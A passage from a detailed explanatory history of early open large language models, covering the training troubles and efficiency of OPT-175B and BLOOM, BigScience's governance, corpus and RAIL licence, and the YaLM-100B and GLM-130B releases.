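or about 50 hours for the 992 GPUs that Meta used. At that rate Meta should have had about 30 failures in two months.

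OPT-175B's training run had far more hardware failures than BLOOM's. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines. For each manual restart, the team paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. From the number of other replacements, they estimated that the software had also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. That makes roughly 105 restarts, or one every 14 hours. If each of Meta's machines held eight GPUs, as BLOOM's did, the run used 124 machines at a time, and the team replaced nearly as many as it had started with.

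Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports one or two GPU failures a week on a new cluster of about 400 GPUs. At that rate, 992 GPUs would have 22 to 45 failures in nine weeks, close to the figure from Epoch AI's rate. Cluster size explains only part of the difference from Meta's count. Meta also counted faults in other parts of the machines, which may explain some of it.

### Loss divergences

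Training can also go wrong when every machine works. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It should fall quickly at first and then slowly. In a loss divergence, it rises sharply and stays high, usually because one update changed the weights so much that the next updates increased the loss further.

BigScience's engineers logged a milder case in the summer of 2021, during a trial run with 13 billion parameters. The loss rose from 2.77 to 8.72 within 20 steps. The average probability the model gave the correct token fell from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 6,100. The run recovered on its own after about 500 steps, or three hours, and a smaller spike followed. The engineers discussed possible causes but never settled on one.

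The number format makes such trouble more likely. To save memory and time, Meta stored OPT-175B's weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers above about 65,500. FP16 also rounds very small numbers to zero, which would erase many of the corrections that training depends on. Developers therefore multiply the loss by a large factor before calculating the corrections, then divide the corrections by the same factor. The software lowers this factor automatically whenever a result is too large for the format. In BigScience's trial run, the factor fell from 65,536 to 4,096 during the spike.

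Zhang and colleagues noticed that OPT-175B's loss tended to diverge when the loss-scaling factor crashed towards zero and the activations in the model's last layer suddenly grew. After a divergence, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations had shrunk.

Early in training, they also changed the gradient clipping. The gradient, g, is the full set of corrections for one step, and clipping limits its overall size to a threshold c:

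if ‖g‖ > c, replace g with g × c / ‖g‖

The team cut the clipping threshold c from 1.0 to 0.3, which limited the damage a single bad batch of text could do. A gradient of size 2 now shrank to 15% of its size instead of 50%, and one of size 0.5 shrank to 60% instead of staying unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also reset the loss factor mid-run, which rescued training after some divergences but not others. Switching to a newer version of Megatron, the Nvidia library underneath metaseq, slowed the growth of the model's activations and made training faster. They made all these changes in a single run, so their account is weak evidence about which ones were necessary.

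### How long OPT-175B should have taken

For the 300 billion tokens in Meta's schedule, the usual estimate of the arithmetic is

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

and Meta reported speeds of up to 147 teraFLOPS per GPU, less than half of the chip's theoretical maximum of 312. At that speed the whole cluster performs

992 × (1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.46 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

and finishes in about 25 days.

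The true figure is probably closer to 33 days. If the program discarded intermediate results and recalculated them, as EleutherAI's did, the factor in the first formula is 8 and the total is 4.2 × 10²³ operations, close to Meta's own total of 4.3 × 10²³. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, one reader's notes, gives a similar estimate of about 4 × 10²³ operations and 34 to 35 days on 1,000 GPUs.

The run lasted 63 days, from November 5, 2021, to January 6, 2022, so Meta's cluster did about 53% of the work it could have done at full speed. Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, has put the duration at 56 days, which would raise the share to 59%. If the 147 teraFLOPS figure excludes the repeated calculations, the shares would be 40% and 45%.

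The lost time in these percentages includes downtime, periods when the GPUs ran below top speed, and work the team discarded when it returned to an earlier checkpoint. *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters*, a later paper by Meta researchers, calls a similar measure the effective training time ratio, which is productive running time divided by available time. A cloud company usually cannot calculate this ratio for its customers because it cannot see whether a running program is making progress. Outsiders can learn it only if the developer publishes something like Meta's notes.

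### BLOOM's public run

BigScience began training BLOOM on March 11, 2022, and a program uploaded the first training curves that day (upload history of BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs*, 2022). During the run, BigScience copied its logs to a public page every hour (BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*). Anyone could watch the loss fall, follow a Twitter account about the training or email questions to the team. The engineers also published chronicles of their problems, including a "prequel" about the preparations.

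BigScience (2022) announced during the run that it was using 416 GPUs, while most later descriptions have 384. Both numbers are right because the cluster had 52 machines with eight GPUs each, but BLOOM trained on 48 of them, or 384 GPUs. The other four machines, with 32 GPUs, were in reserve.

When a GPU broke, the engineers could use one of the spare machines while the supercomputer's staff replaced the part. They saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of training on average. With one or two failures a week, that is less than 2% of the time. They had first planned to save every 250 steps, or about every eight hours at full speed, but a crash that destroyed a few hours of work led them to save more often. The drawback was the size of a full checkpoint, which takes up 2.3 terabytes. The weights alone need only 329 gigabytes, but resuming a run properly also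 requires the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight.

Software problems delayed BLOOM's training longer per incident than broken GPUs did. Several times the run stopped for five to ten hours because the disks had filled up or the program had frozen. Stas Bekman, a Hugging Face engineer who posts on GitHub as stas00 (2022), described one such freeze on May 18, 2022. The program had frozen while measuring the loss on held-back text, as it had before. This time a tracing tool showed what each process was doing, and Daniel Hesslow, another participant, traced the fault to a bug in PyTorch, the library the training code was built on. PyTorch's developers were supposed to have fixed the bug already. The team worked around it by loading the held-back text without separate helper processes, which slowed training by about 5 teraFLOPS.

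The supercomputer's job scheduler caused some of the trouble. In August 2021, a GPU memory error crashed the 13-billion-parameter trial run while nobody was watching. The scheduler started the next job on the same faulty machine, and that job crashed at once. The engineers could not tell from the error message which machine had failed, so they decided to give every machine its own log file. The scheduler also let only the person who had started a job stop it. For BLOOM, the team made the training program check for a particular file before each step and quit if the file existed, so any member could stop the run by creating it.

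BLOOM had no long struggle with diverging loss because BigScience had been through that already. It had spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16 whose loss kept diverging, and Hugging Face calls that attempt a complete failure. The engineers drew three lessons from it:

- The random starting weights had been much too large. Their usual spread was 0.02, and BLOOM used √(1 / (3 × 14,336)) ≈ 0.0048, where 14,336 is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token.
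- An extra layer norm, applied right after the program turns tokens into numbers, made training far more stable.
- BF16 was a safer format than FP16. It also takes 16 bits, but it covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers and gives up precision instead. Olatunji Ruwase wrote the necessary software for BLOOM in early 2022.

Meta may have had little choice but to use FP16, though this looks like a mistake in hindsight because its GPUs could also handle BF16. BigScience, which started training four months after Meta, had to use a pre-release version of PyTorch because the communication software in the previous version did not support BF16.

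BLOOM's logs allow a calculation like the one for OPT-175B. At full size, a step covered 4.19 million tokens and took about 105 seconds. The model finished its first pass through the text, 325 billion tokens, on June 28, after 109 days. At full speed it would have needed

(3.25 × 10¹¹) / (4.19 × 10⁶) × 105 seconds ≈ 94 days

or 86% of the time it took. Part of the rest went into a slow start, because BigScience began with smaller steps that used the GPUs at about half speed.

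| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use | 992 | 384, with 32 in reserve |
| Training period | November 5, 2021 – January 6, 2022 | March 11 – July 5, 2022 |
| GPU-hours | About 1.5 million | About 1 million |
| Tokens | 300 billion planned | About 350 billion |
| Number format | FP16 | BF16 |
| Highest learning rate | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Top speed per GPU | 147 teraFLOPS | About 150 teraFLOPS |
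| Share of full-speed work done | About 53% | About 86% |

BLOOM was trained on more text than OPT-175B in a third fewer GPU-hours, although its GPUs were no faster. The number format, fewer hardware faults and the lower learning rate probably all helped. The comparison somewhat favors BLOOM, because its team had learned what to avoid from the failed 104-billion-parameter run, which the table omits. BigScience put the cost of its computing, including preliminary experiments and smaller models, at the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud prices (BigScience's *bloom-1b1*).

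### Why few developers publish such records

Hugging Face wrote its account of BLOOM because people often complained that companies withheld their models but rarely noticed that they also withheld the knowledge of how to train them. Research papers normally describe the settings that worked and leave out abandoned runs and broken machines, which take up space, make the team look clumsy and would help competitors avoid the same expensive failures.

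A logbook can also help the technology spread, because it passes on some of the experience that Cottier found to be scarce, even to people who have never worked at a large laboratory. Meta restricted access to OPT-175B's weights but not to its logbook, although a well-funded group that wanted to train its own model might have found the logbook more useful than the weights.

Most of the readers on record were students and teachers. In the forum thread *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a student in a machine-learning course recommended the logbook as a model of record-keeping and described it as 114 pages on months of round-the-clock work by nine people. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* appear to draw on the same logbook. According to these notes, the team watched the loss and other measurements live, decided that its first full-scale run had serious problems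 and abandoned run 11 for run 12. The course notes use the case to argue for cheap tests before expensive runs. In July 2022 Meta said it hoped its own notes would help newcomers to the field.

*Resources* (2024), part of Bekman's ML Engineering, lists public logbooks from the training of large models. For 2021 and 2022, it contains BigScience's records of BLOOM and of the earlier experiments, Meta's logbook, and one from the GLM-130B team. Meta is the only very large company of these groups. For 2023, it includes Hugging Face's log for IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text.

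Some developers have since described their hardware trouble without publishing a full daily log. The AI company Imbue reported that about 10% of the machines in its cluster for a 70-billion-parameter model failed to boot at first, which it called typical. In 2024, Meta reported 419 failures in 54 days of training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. Automatic recovery handled 99% of them.

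## BLOOM: collective governance and a licence that restricts use

BigScience published its training logs hour by hour, and its members could follow most of its other decisions. Whereas Meta had chosen OPT's training text and access rules internally, several hundred volunteers picked BLOOM's languages, collected much of its text and wrote a licence that lets anyone download and modify the model but forbids thirteen kinds of use.

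### A workshop built around a supercomputer

The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and representatives of two French public bodies: GENCI, which commissioned the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, which operates it. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that they soon agreed to train a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training such models without scrutiny from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to harm. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) estimates the project's grant of computing time at about €3 million.

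The workshop opened in May 2021 and grew from ten working groups to 30, on subjects such as privacy, model design, testing, carbon emissions and law. Participants could join several groups or start new ones, and everyone could read the shared documents. Groups worked by consensus and could go ahead with a decision once they had dealt with the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise.

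The members also wrote an ethical charter that commits BigScience to inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Any member who disagreed with one of these values had a right to object. In the charter, BigScience promises to release the model "on an open basis" while taking the risks of its use into account, and leaves the details to the licence. Members approved the final version through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues concede that this left less room for nuance than a discussion would have, but it reached people who had no time for ethical debates.

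More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released data, code and models for 365. The rest may have helped in ways that left no record. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end. They praised the project's openness, but most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier.

Consensus decision-making also conflicted with the supercomputer's timetable, which fixed when the training text had to be ready. When a group could not meet a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. It also employed the two people who managed the overall schedule, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, doubt that the project would have succeeded without this support. BigScience was therefore less independent of its corporate host than its charter suggests,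 although their account contains no example of Hugging Face overruling the volunteers.

BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long. People with jobs in industry could join an informal collaboration without asking their managers for formal approval, but BigScience could not pay contributors, buy licences for text or own the model.

### Choosing 46 languages

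The choice of languages, which Le Scao and colleagues describe in three steps, shows how the consensus worked in practice. The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers for each. On the advice of language communities, they then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Finally, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding the processing of its text.

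That last condition was a response to a known problem. Developers often use software to sort web pages by language without having anyone who reads the language check the results. The rule gave every added language a few people who would check them.

It also made the list of languages depend on who volunteered. The final 46 include Basque and Catalan but not Russian, German, Japanese or Korean. The charter had set an immediate goal of covering the world's 20 most spoken languages. Some speakers of the missing languages took part. Machine Learning Tokyo, a community group, helped run the events at which volunteers listed sources, and German was the second most represented language in the closing survey, after English. Presumably too few of these people curated text. The count of 46 treats simplified and traditional Chinese as two languages.

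Coverage was very uneven. The table gives each group's share of the finished training text, calculated from the sizes that Le Scao and colleagues report.

| Language or group | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| English | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 16.2% |
| French | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 10.8% |
| 13 programming languages | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 4.6% |
| 18 other languages, mostly Asian | 9.7% |
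| 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa | 0.03% |

Nearly half of BLOOM's 46 languages together make up 0.03 per cent of the training text, and Swahili and Yoruba account for three quarters of that. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short novel. BLOOM can hardly have learned much Chitumbuka from so little text, so the figure of 46 languages reflects the project's intentions more than the model's abilities. The shares of languages such as Hindi and Chinese are somewhat inflated because they are measured in bytes, and characters in those scripts take more bytes to store than Latin letters.

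### Sourcing the ROOTS corpus

The finished collection, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes in 498 datasets. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that people chose the sources of 62% of it. The volunteers held hackathons with local communities, including LatinX in AI and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Participants recorded 252 sources in a shared catalogue, with at least 21 for each language category, though the Niger-Congo family seems to have counted as one category. They also proposed 456 websites, partly so that the English, Spanish and Chinese text would come from more parts of the world. The team fetched these sites' pages from Common Crawl's archive and later dropped every site that yielded less than two megabytes.

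The other 38% came from OSCAR, a version of Common Crawl that others had already sorted by language. BigScience used OSCAR because the project was about a third short of the text it needed to make good use of its computing time, and because it feared that a model trained without a web crawl would be hard to compare with earlier ones.

Native speakers set the filters for the OSCAR text. For each language they chose cut-off points for signs of spam, such as repeated words or too few function words, and listed words typical of pornographic advertising. The organisers asked them to leave out general terms about sexuality. An earlier project's blocklist had deleted text by gay and transgender people and text in African American English. The filters removed 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones. BigScience used OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which speakers had set filters.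 None of the 22 African languages was among them, which contributed to their tiny share of the corpus.

BigScience handled duplicates better than EleutherAI, which had used the Pile as it was. A search for repeated long passages found that they made up about 22% of the OSCAR text. The team removed near-duplicates, along with email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. A bug in the code filter restricted the GitHub files to those under the GPL, a licence whose terms carry over to modified versions of the code.

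The people who wrote the text had little say in its use. BigScience asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, but Laurençon and colleagues admit that identifying and asking the individual writers in a web crawl is "next to impossible". They also acknowledge that the removal of personal details was far from exhaustive, and that ROOTS over-represents privileged voices because it relies on medium to large digitised collections.

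BigScience released the data more cautiously than the model. It could distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners. Users had to commit to the ethical charter to get these datasets, and researchers who needed the whole corpus had to fill in a sign-up form. Anyone could download BLOOM itself, and copies saved during training, under a new licence.

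### What the licence permits and forbids

The Responsible AI License (RAIL), dated May 19, 2022, begins like an ordinary permissive licence. BigScience (2022) grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy, modify and distribute the model. Users may fine-tune it, sell access to it and put their own licence terms on their modifications. They owe BigScience nothing for the text the model generates.

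An attachment then lists thirteen forbidden uses. They fall roughly into these groups:

- anything that breaks the law;
- harming particular people, for example by exploiting minors, spreading false information in order to hurt someone, exposing personal data, defamation, harassment or impersonation;
- discrimination, and manipulation that exploits people's age or disability;
- publishing text "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated";
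- uses in which a mistake could do serious damage, namely medical advice, policing, justice, immigration and asylum, and fully automated decisions that affect someone's legal rights.

Unlike Meta's licence for OPT, BLOOM's licence allows commercial use and does not mention the military, surveillance or nuclear technology. A defence ministry could use BLOOM to summarise reports, but OPT's licence would forbid this. However, BLOOM's licence prohibits use in several sensitive settings where OPT's licence lets holders use the model at their own risk.

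Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version must also give the recipient a copy of the licence and include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement covers it. A company that lets customers use the model over the internet counts as distributing it. Modified versions include fine-tuned models and new models trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave like BLOOM. BigScience published its code separately under Apache 2.0, without these restrictions.

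### A firm that breaks the terms

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes BLOOM on medical records to explain blood tests, then sells the service to clinics over the internet. The licence permits downloading and fine-tuning the model, but item 12 on its list of use restrictions forbids using it "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

The firm is in breach as soon as the model interprets a patient's results, and arguably earlier, because fine-tuning counts as a use under the licence. It also has to impose the same ban on the clinics, which would prohibit them from using the product they pay for. If it leaves the ban out of their contracts, it commits a second breach. A clinic that received the licence is also in breach, but one that never saw it probably hasn't agreed to its terms, even though the licence is written to bind anybody who uses the model.

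It is less clear who could sue. The licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, which it defines as whoever owns the copyright or acts for the owner. BigScience cannot go to court because it is not a legal entity. A claimant would have to show ownership of rights in the weights, which hundreds of people and their employers helped create. Hugging Face would be the most likely claimant, and ScanCode LicenseDB lists it as the licence's owner, but the licence never names it as the rights holder. Patients are not parties to the licence, so a patient who was harmed would sue the firm or clinic under ordinary negligence or product liability law, and BLOOM's licence would hardly matter.

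A successful claimant would mainly want a court order to stop the service. Damages would probably be small, since BigScience gives the model away and would struggle to prove a financial loss. The licence sets no penalty for a breach and does not say which country's law applies. It also has no general clause that ends the firm's rights after a breach, whereas OPT's licence ends automatically. The claimant could argue that a forbidden use was never licensed and therefore infringes copyright. The firm could reply that the licence describes the rights it grants as "irrevocable".

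That argument has some support from ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free software licence could be copyright infringement, even though nobody had paid for the software. But the ruling helps only if copyright protects a model's weights. A training program calculates the weights, and many lawyers doubt that they have the human author that copyright law requires.

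BigScience also reserved the right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. This could work against someone who uses BLOOM through Hugging Face's servers, but not against the firm, which has its own copy. BigScience would also be unlikely to find out about the service unless a customer or an employee reported it.

### Why neither Apache 2.0 nor an application form

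BigScience wanted speakers of all its languages to be able to examine the model after the workshop ended, wherever they lived and whoever employed them. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, give this as the reason for making the weights broadly available. Meta's access system, which favoured published researchers at recognised institutions, would have excluded many of the people who had helped choose BLOOM's training text.

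An Apache licence, which BigScience had used for its code, would have met that aim. BigScience wanted more than that for the model because an open licence "does not inherently mean" that people will use the material responsibly, as BigScience argues in *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an OECD entry in a catalogue of AI governance tools.

The group first considered a noncommercial licence but dropped the idea, because its members could not agree on what counts as commercial and because whether a use was commercial often had little to do with whether it was dangerous. The second reason is also a sound objection to Meta's approach, since a volunteer can harass people without earning anything and a company that sells a translation tool may do no harm.

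To decide which uses to forbid, the drafters drew on the ethical charter, BLOOM's model card (the document that describes its limits), participants' opinions and the European Union's draft AI Act. *Inside a radical new project to democratize AI* (2022) reports that Danish Contractor, who helped write the licence, described it as an experiment in self-regulation before the law caught up. The article concluded that nothing would stop anyone from abusing BLOOM.

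### Objections and replies

Like OPT, BLOOM is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because its licence rules out some uses. ScanCode LicenseDB classes the licence as "Proprietary Free". The drafters formed the RAIL Initiative with others to promote such licences, and they explain in its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that "open" means free access, reuse and redistribution. Open Future's *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL, and openness of AI* (2022) described a new approach to open licensing that challenged established ideas of openness. The Open Source Initiative's blog post *On the emerging landscape of open AI* described the licence as an attempt to combine open sharing with a vision of responsible AI.

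The disagreement over the word matters in practice because a programmer who uses open-source software can rely on a known set of freedoms without reading each licence. With BLOOM, every company in the chain has to check its own use against the licence's list of restricted uses, and it may get the terms wrong. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, tells its developers in its *BigScience RAIL Guide* to consult its open-source office before they build on the model. The guide also lists a duty to supply a model card, but the licence contains no such duty.

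Some of the terms are too broad or too vague. The licence forbids generating information "to be used for" the "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes". Its example is predicting that somebody will commit a crime, but the term would also seem to stop a charity from using BLOOM to help refugees write their asylum applications in French, a use that suits a model whose main strength is its range of languages. Another term forbids any use that "has the effect of" discriminating, even unintentionally, so biased output from the model could put an innocent user in breach.

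A researcher raised a different problem in the forum thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. He works on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship. The method fails if the text is labelled as machine-written, so the labelling rule would outlaw his whole field if widely adopted. A BigScience member promised to discuss the point with others.

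The RAIL Initiative suggests that people whose harmless use is banned by a licence should ask the licensor for an exemption. This is reasonable advice when the licensor is a company, but it is unclear who could grant an exemption for BLOOM.

The drafters concede that enforcement is uncertain, but believe the restrictions still deter people because the licensor could always choose to act. A harasser or spammer has little reason to fear a lawsuit from a group of volunteers, whereas a hospital supplier or police contractor has lawyers who read licences, and may well choose another model to avoid the risk. The restrictions on medicine, justice and automated decisions are therefore likely to have more effect than those on defamation and false information, although the latter cover more obviously malicious uses.

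Later legal scholarship is mostly sceptical. In a 2024 article, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, which leaves it unclear whether there is anything to license. They thought US copyright law might also block contract claims, and they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over a forbidden use. Companies had suspended accounts, which is possible only when the company runs the model. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because private terms can frighten off honest researchers, as the steganography researcher's complaint illustrates.

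### From BLOOM's licence to OpenRAIL

After the release, people kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute BLOOM, which the name "RAIL" did not make clear. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* counts a licence as a RAIL if it restricts uses and requires later users to accept the same restrictions. The Initiative thought that Meta's OPT licence could also count, although it permits only research. In August 2022 the Initiative introduced the name "Open RAIL" for licences that restrict uses but otherwise allow free use and redistribution.

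In the same month BigScience (2022) published OpenRAIL-M (M for "model"), a general version that any developer could apply to a model. It kept the thirteen restrictions with small changes. The ban on impersonation now applies only if the person impersonated has not consented. The labelling rule now covers people who generate content and place it somewhere, for example through a bot that posts tweets, so people who generate text for private use no longer have to label it.

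The licence spread mainly through image generators. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, came out that August under an adapted version called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. Daniel McDuff and colleagues, including Contractor and other drafters of BLOOM's licence, reported around 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023. That figure probably overstates how many developers chose the licence, because everyone who shares a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion has to pass the restrictions on, so a few popular models can account for thousands of repositories. The figure is better evidence that developers follow this rule, at least formally.

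Developers of other language models also adopted lists of forbidden uses. Meta wrote its own for the Llama 2 models in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenRAIL-M's list almost word for word into the licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024. But a month later DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no such list, and OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for the open-weight models it published in August 2025. A developer that wants many companies to build on its model has good reason to prefer a licence those companies' lawyers already know.

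The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation and social scoring that BLOOM's licence also forbids. The Act applies whatever licence a model carries, and regulators can impose large fines. The licence's restrictions still apply to anyone who accepts them, and they matter most for uses and countries that such laws do not cover.

### Publicly funded successors

The workshop held its last event on May 27, 2022, and some of its groups turned into new projects. BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, trained models for writing programs and released the best known, StarCoder, in 2023 under an OpenRAIL licence. France's research minister had praised BigScience as a public-private collaboration, according to CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. Later European projects also used public supercomputers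 and released free weights. EuroLLM, a European consortium, trained models on a Spanish public machine to cover all 24 official EU languages.

Switzerland went furthest with Apertus, a model released in September 2025 by two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. It has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its training data contained 15 trillion tokens, about forty times as many as BLOOM's, and covered more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, a smaller share than in ROOTS.

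The Swiss team excluded websites that had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, including pages archived before the request. It did not ask each writer for consent, but it gave website owners a way to refuse, which ROOTS mostly lacked for its web crawl. The team also published the means to rebuild its training data, whereas BigScience could share fewer than half of its datasets. The Swiss team released its weights under Apache 2.0.

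## The 100-billion-parameter releases from China and Russia

BLOOM was one of three models near GPT-3's size whose weights came out in the summer of 2022. The Russian company Yandex had published YaLM-100B a few weeks earlier, and a Chinese team from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released GLM-130B on August 4. BigScience had settled BLOOM's release terms with many volunteers, whereas Yandex decided alone what to publish and the Tsinghua group decided with its sponsor.

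| | YaLM-100B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 75% Russian, 25% English | Half Chinese, half English |
| Processors | 800 Nvidia A100s | 768 Nvidia A100s |
| Training time | About 65 days | 58 days |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 400 billion |
| Operations, by the usual estimate | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Graphics memory needed to run it | About 200 GB | About 260 GB, or 70 GB compressed |
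| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Noncommercial research only |

### YaLM-100B

Yandex already used smaller relatives of YaLM-100B in its search engine and its voice assistant, Alice, according to Analytics India Magazine. It took a quarter of the model's training text from EleutherAI's Pile and collected the rest itself. According to the project's front page on GitHub, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *YaLM 100B*, Yandex reduced about 100 terabytes of Russian web pages from its search index to one terabyte. It kept one text from each cluster of near-duplicates and threw out pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive. It then trained a classifier to recognise good writing, using as examples pages that people had linked to in Russian tweets with at least one reply. The surviving pages made up about half of the training mix. News and books supplied most of the remaining Russian text.

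Training YaLM took a little under 60% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The run used 800 GPUs for 65 days, which works out to about 40 teraFLOPS per GPU. Meta averaged about 58 teraFLOPS per GPU with OPT-175B on the same kind of chip, despite its hardware failures. The front page doesn't explain the gap, but it refers readers to two articles, in English and Russian, about how Yandex sped up and stabilised the training.

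Yandex said that training such models took years of work, experts and millions of dollars, so only the largest companies could develop them, and that their development could slow down without new research. Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022) noted that this closely resembled Meta's explanation for OPT a month before. But unlike Meta, Yandex let anyone use its model commercially. Its statements, as reported in the press, were about access and progress and did not mention misuse.

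Yandex released the model four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The company had made a first-quarter loss and warned of harm from sanctions, according to The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*, and its chief executive had resigned after the EU put him on its sanctions list. A free model may have been a cheap way to keep some goodwill among foreign developers, though Yandex never gave that as a reason.

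Yandex released YaLM-100B under a permissive licence but published limited information about it. Users got the weights, the vocabulary and charts of the training run. The GitHub page offers no download of the Russian training text, and it says the accompanying code is a stock example from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library with small changes, not the code that trained the model. It links to the two articles instead of a research paper. Neither this page nor the brief model card on Hugging Face reports any test of accuracy, stereotypes or toxic output. A company could legally build a product on the model from the day of its release, but it would have had to run its own tests to learn, for example, how the model responded to insulting prompts in Russian.

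### Large Chinese models that stayed with their makers

Chinese developers had announced models larger than GPT-3 well before GLM-130B. *PanGu-α* (2021) presented a model in four sizes of up to 200 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text with 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors. It appeared eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, although Cottier judged the model clearly weaker than GPT-3. *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on using such models for psychological counselling, notes that the largest version is not open source. Versions of up to 13 billion parameters were released to the public.

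*Yuan 1.0* followed in October 2021 with 245 billion parameters. Its makers at the server company Inspur filtered 850 terabytes of raw web data down to 5 terabytes of Chinese text. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan had 260 billion parameters. In the GLM-130B paper, Zeng and colleagues count all three among the models that the public could not use or could use only through a limited API.

WuDao 2.0, from 2021, had by far the most parameters, 1.75 trillion. Zeng and colleagues, who had helped build it, point out that this count is not comparable with GPT-3's. WuDao is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that part of its network is divided into sections, 480 in this case, and each token passes through only a few of them. Most of its weights are therefore unused for any given token, whereas GPT-3 uses all of its weights for every token.

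Huawei, Inspur and Baidu each described a large model in a paper and kept it on their own machines, much as OpenAI had done.

### Training GLM-130B

The Tsinghua group conceived its project in December 2021 because GPT-3 was unavailable to most people in the world and worked mainly in English. It wanted a model that anyone could download and run on one server. No organisation would fund a model that large and let the team give it away until late April 2022, when Zhipu AI, a start-up with close ties to the group, offered its GPUs. Until then, the team tested its program on whatever machines it could borrow, including some with Chinese chips from Huawei, Hygon and Sunway. The program ran on all three, but the team trained the final model on Nvidia chips.

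GLM-130B was trained to fill in blanks, whereas GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token. The training program replaced one or more stretches of text with markers, and the model generated the missing text one token at a time. It could use all the remaining text, on both sides of each gap. In 30% of the training sequences, the blanks were short, averaging three tokens, and covered 15% of the text. In the other 70%, the program removed the end of the passage to train the model to continue a text, much as GPT-3 does.

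Reading context in both directions seems to have helped GLM-130B. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2% and GPT-3 scored 76.2%. When the researchers made GLM-130B read only from left to right, its score fell to about the level of GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

The team's other headline result needs more caution. On a collection of 24 varied tasks, GLM-130B led GPT-3 by nine percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt, but by only two with three examples. About 5% of its training tokens came from existing test-like tasks rewritten as instructions, which probably gave it practice in following a bare instruction. The team also mistakenly included tasks it had meant to keep out of training. It corrected this after about 20,000 steps, but noted that the model retained what it had learned from them. Zeng and colleagues left the affected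 datasets out of most comparisons and advise users to do the same.

Training at this size failed more than 30 times before the final run. One trial failed after a week because different parts of the model were receiving mismatched inputs and answers. Most failures were loss divergences like those Meta had encountered, and the team traced them to three sources.

- The numbers passing through the deeper layers grew too large. The team tried several arrangements of layer norm, the rescaling step, and settled on a recent one called DeepNorm.
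- The scores that attention uses to compare tokens exceeded what the 16-bit format FP16 can hold. The team calculated that one step in 32 bits.
- The corrections to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, were often far larger than those to other layers, and a sudden jump in them tended to come a few steps before a collapse.

The remedy for the embedding layer was a small trick. In place of the embedding weights E, the program used

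α × E + (1 − α) × constant copy of E, with α = 0.1

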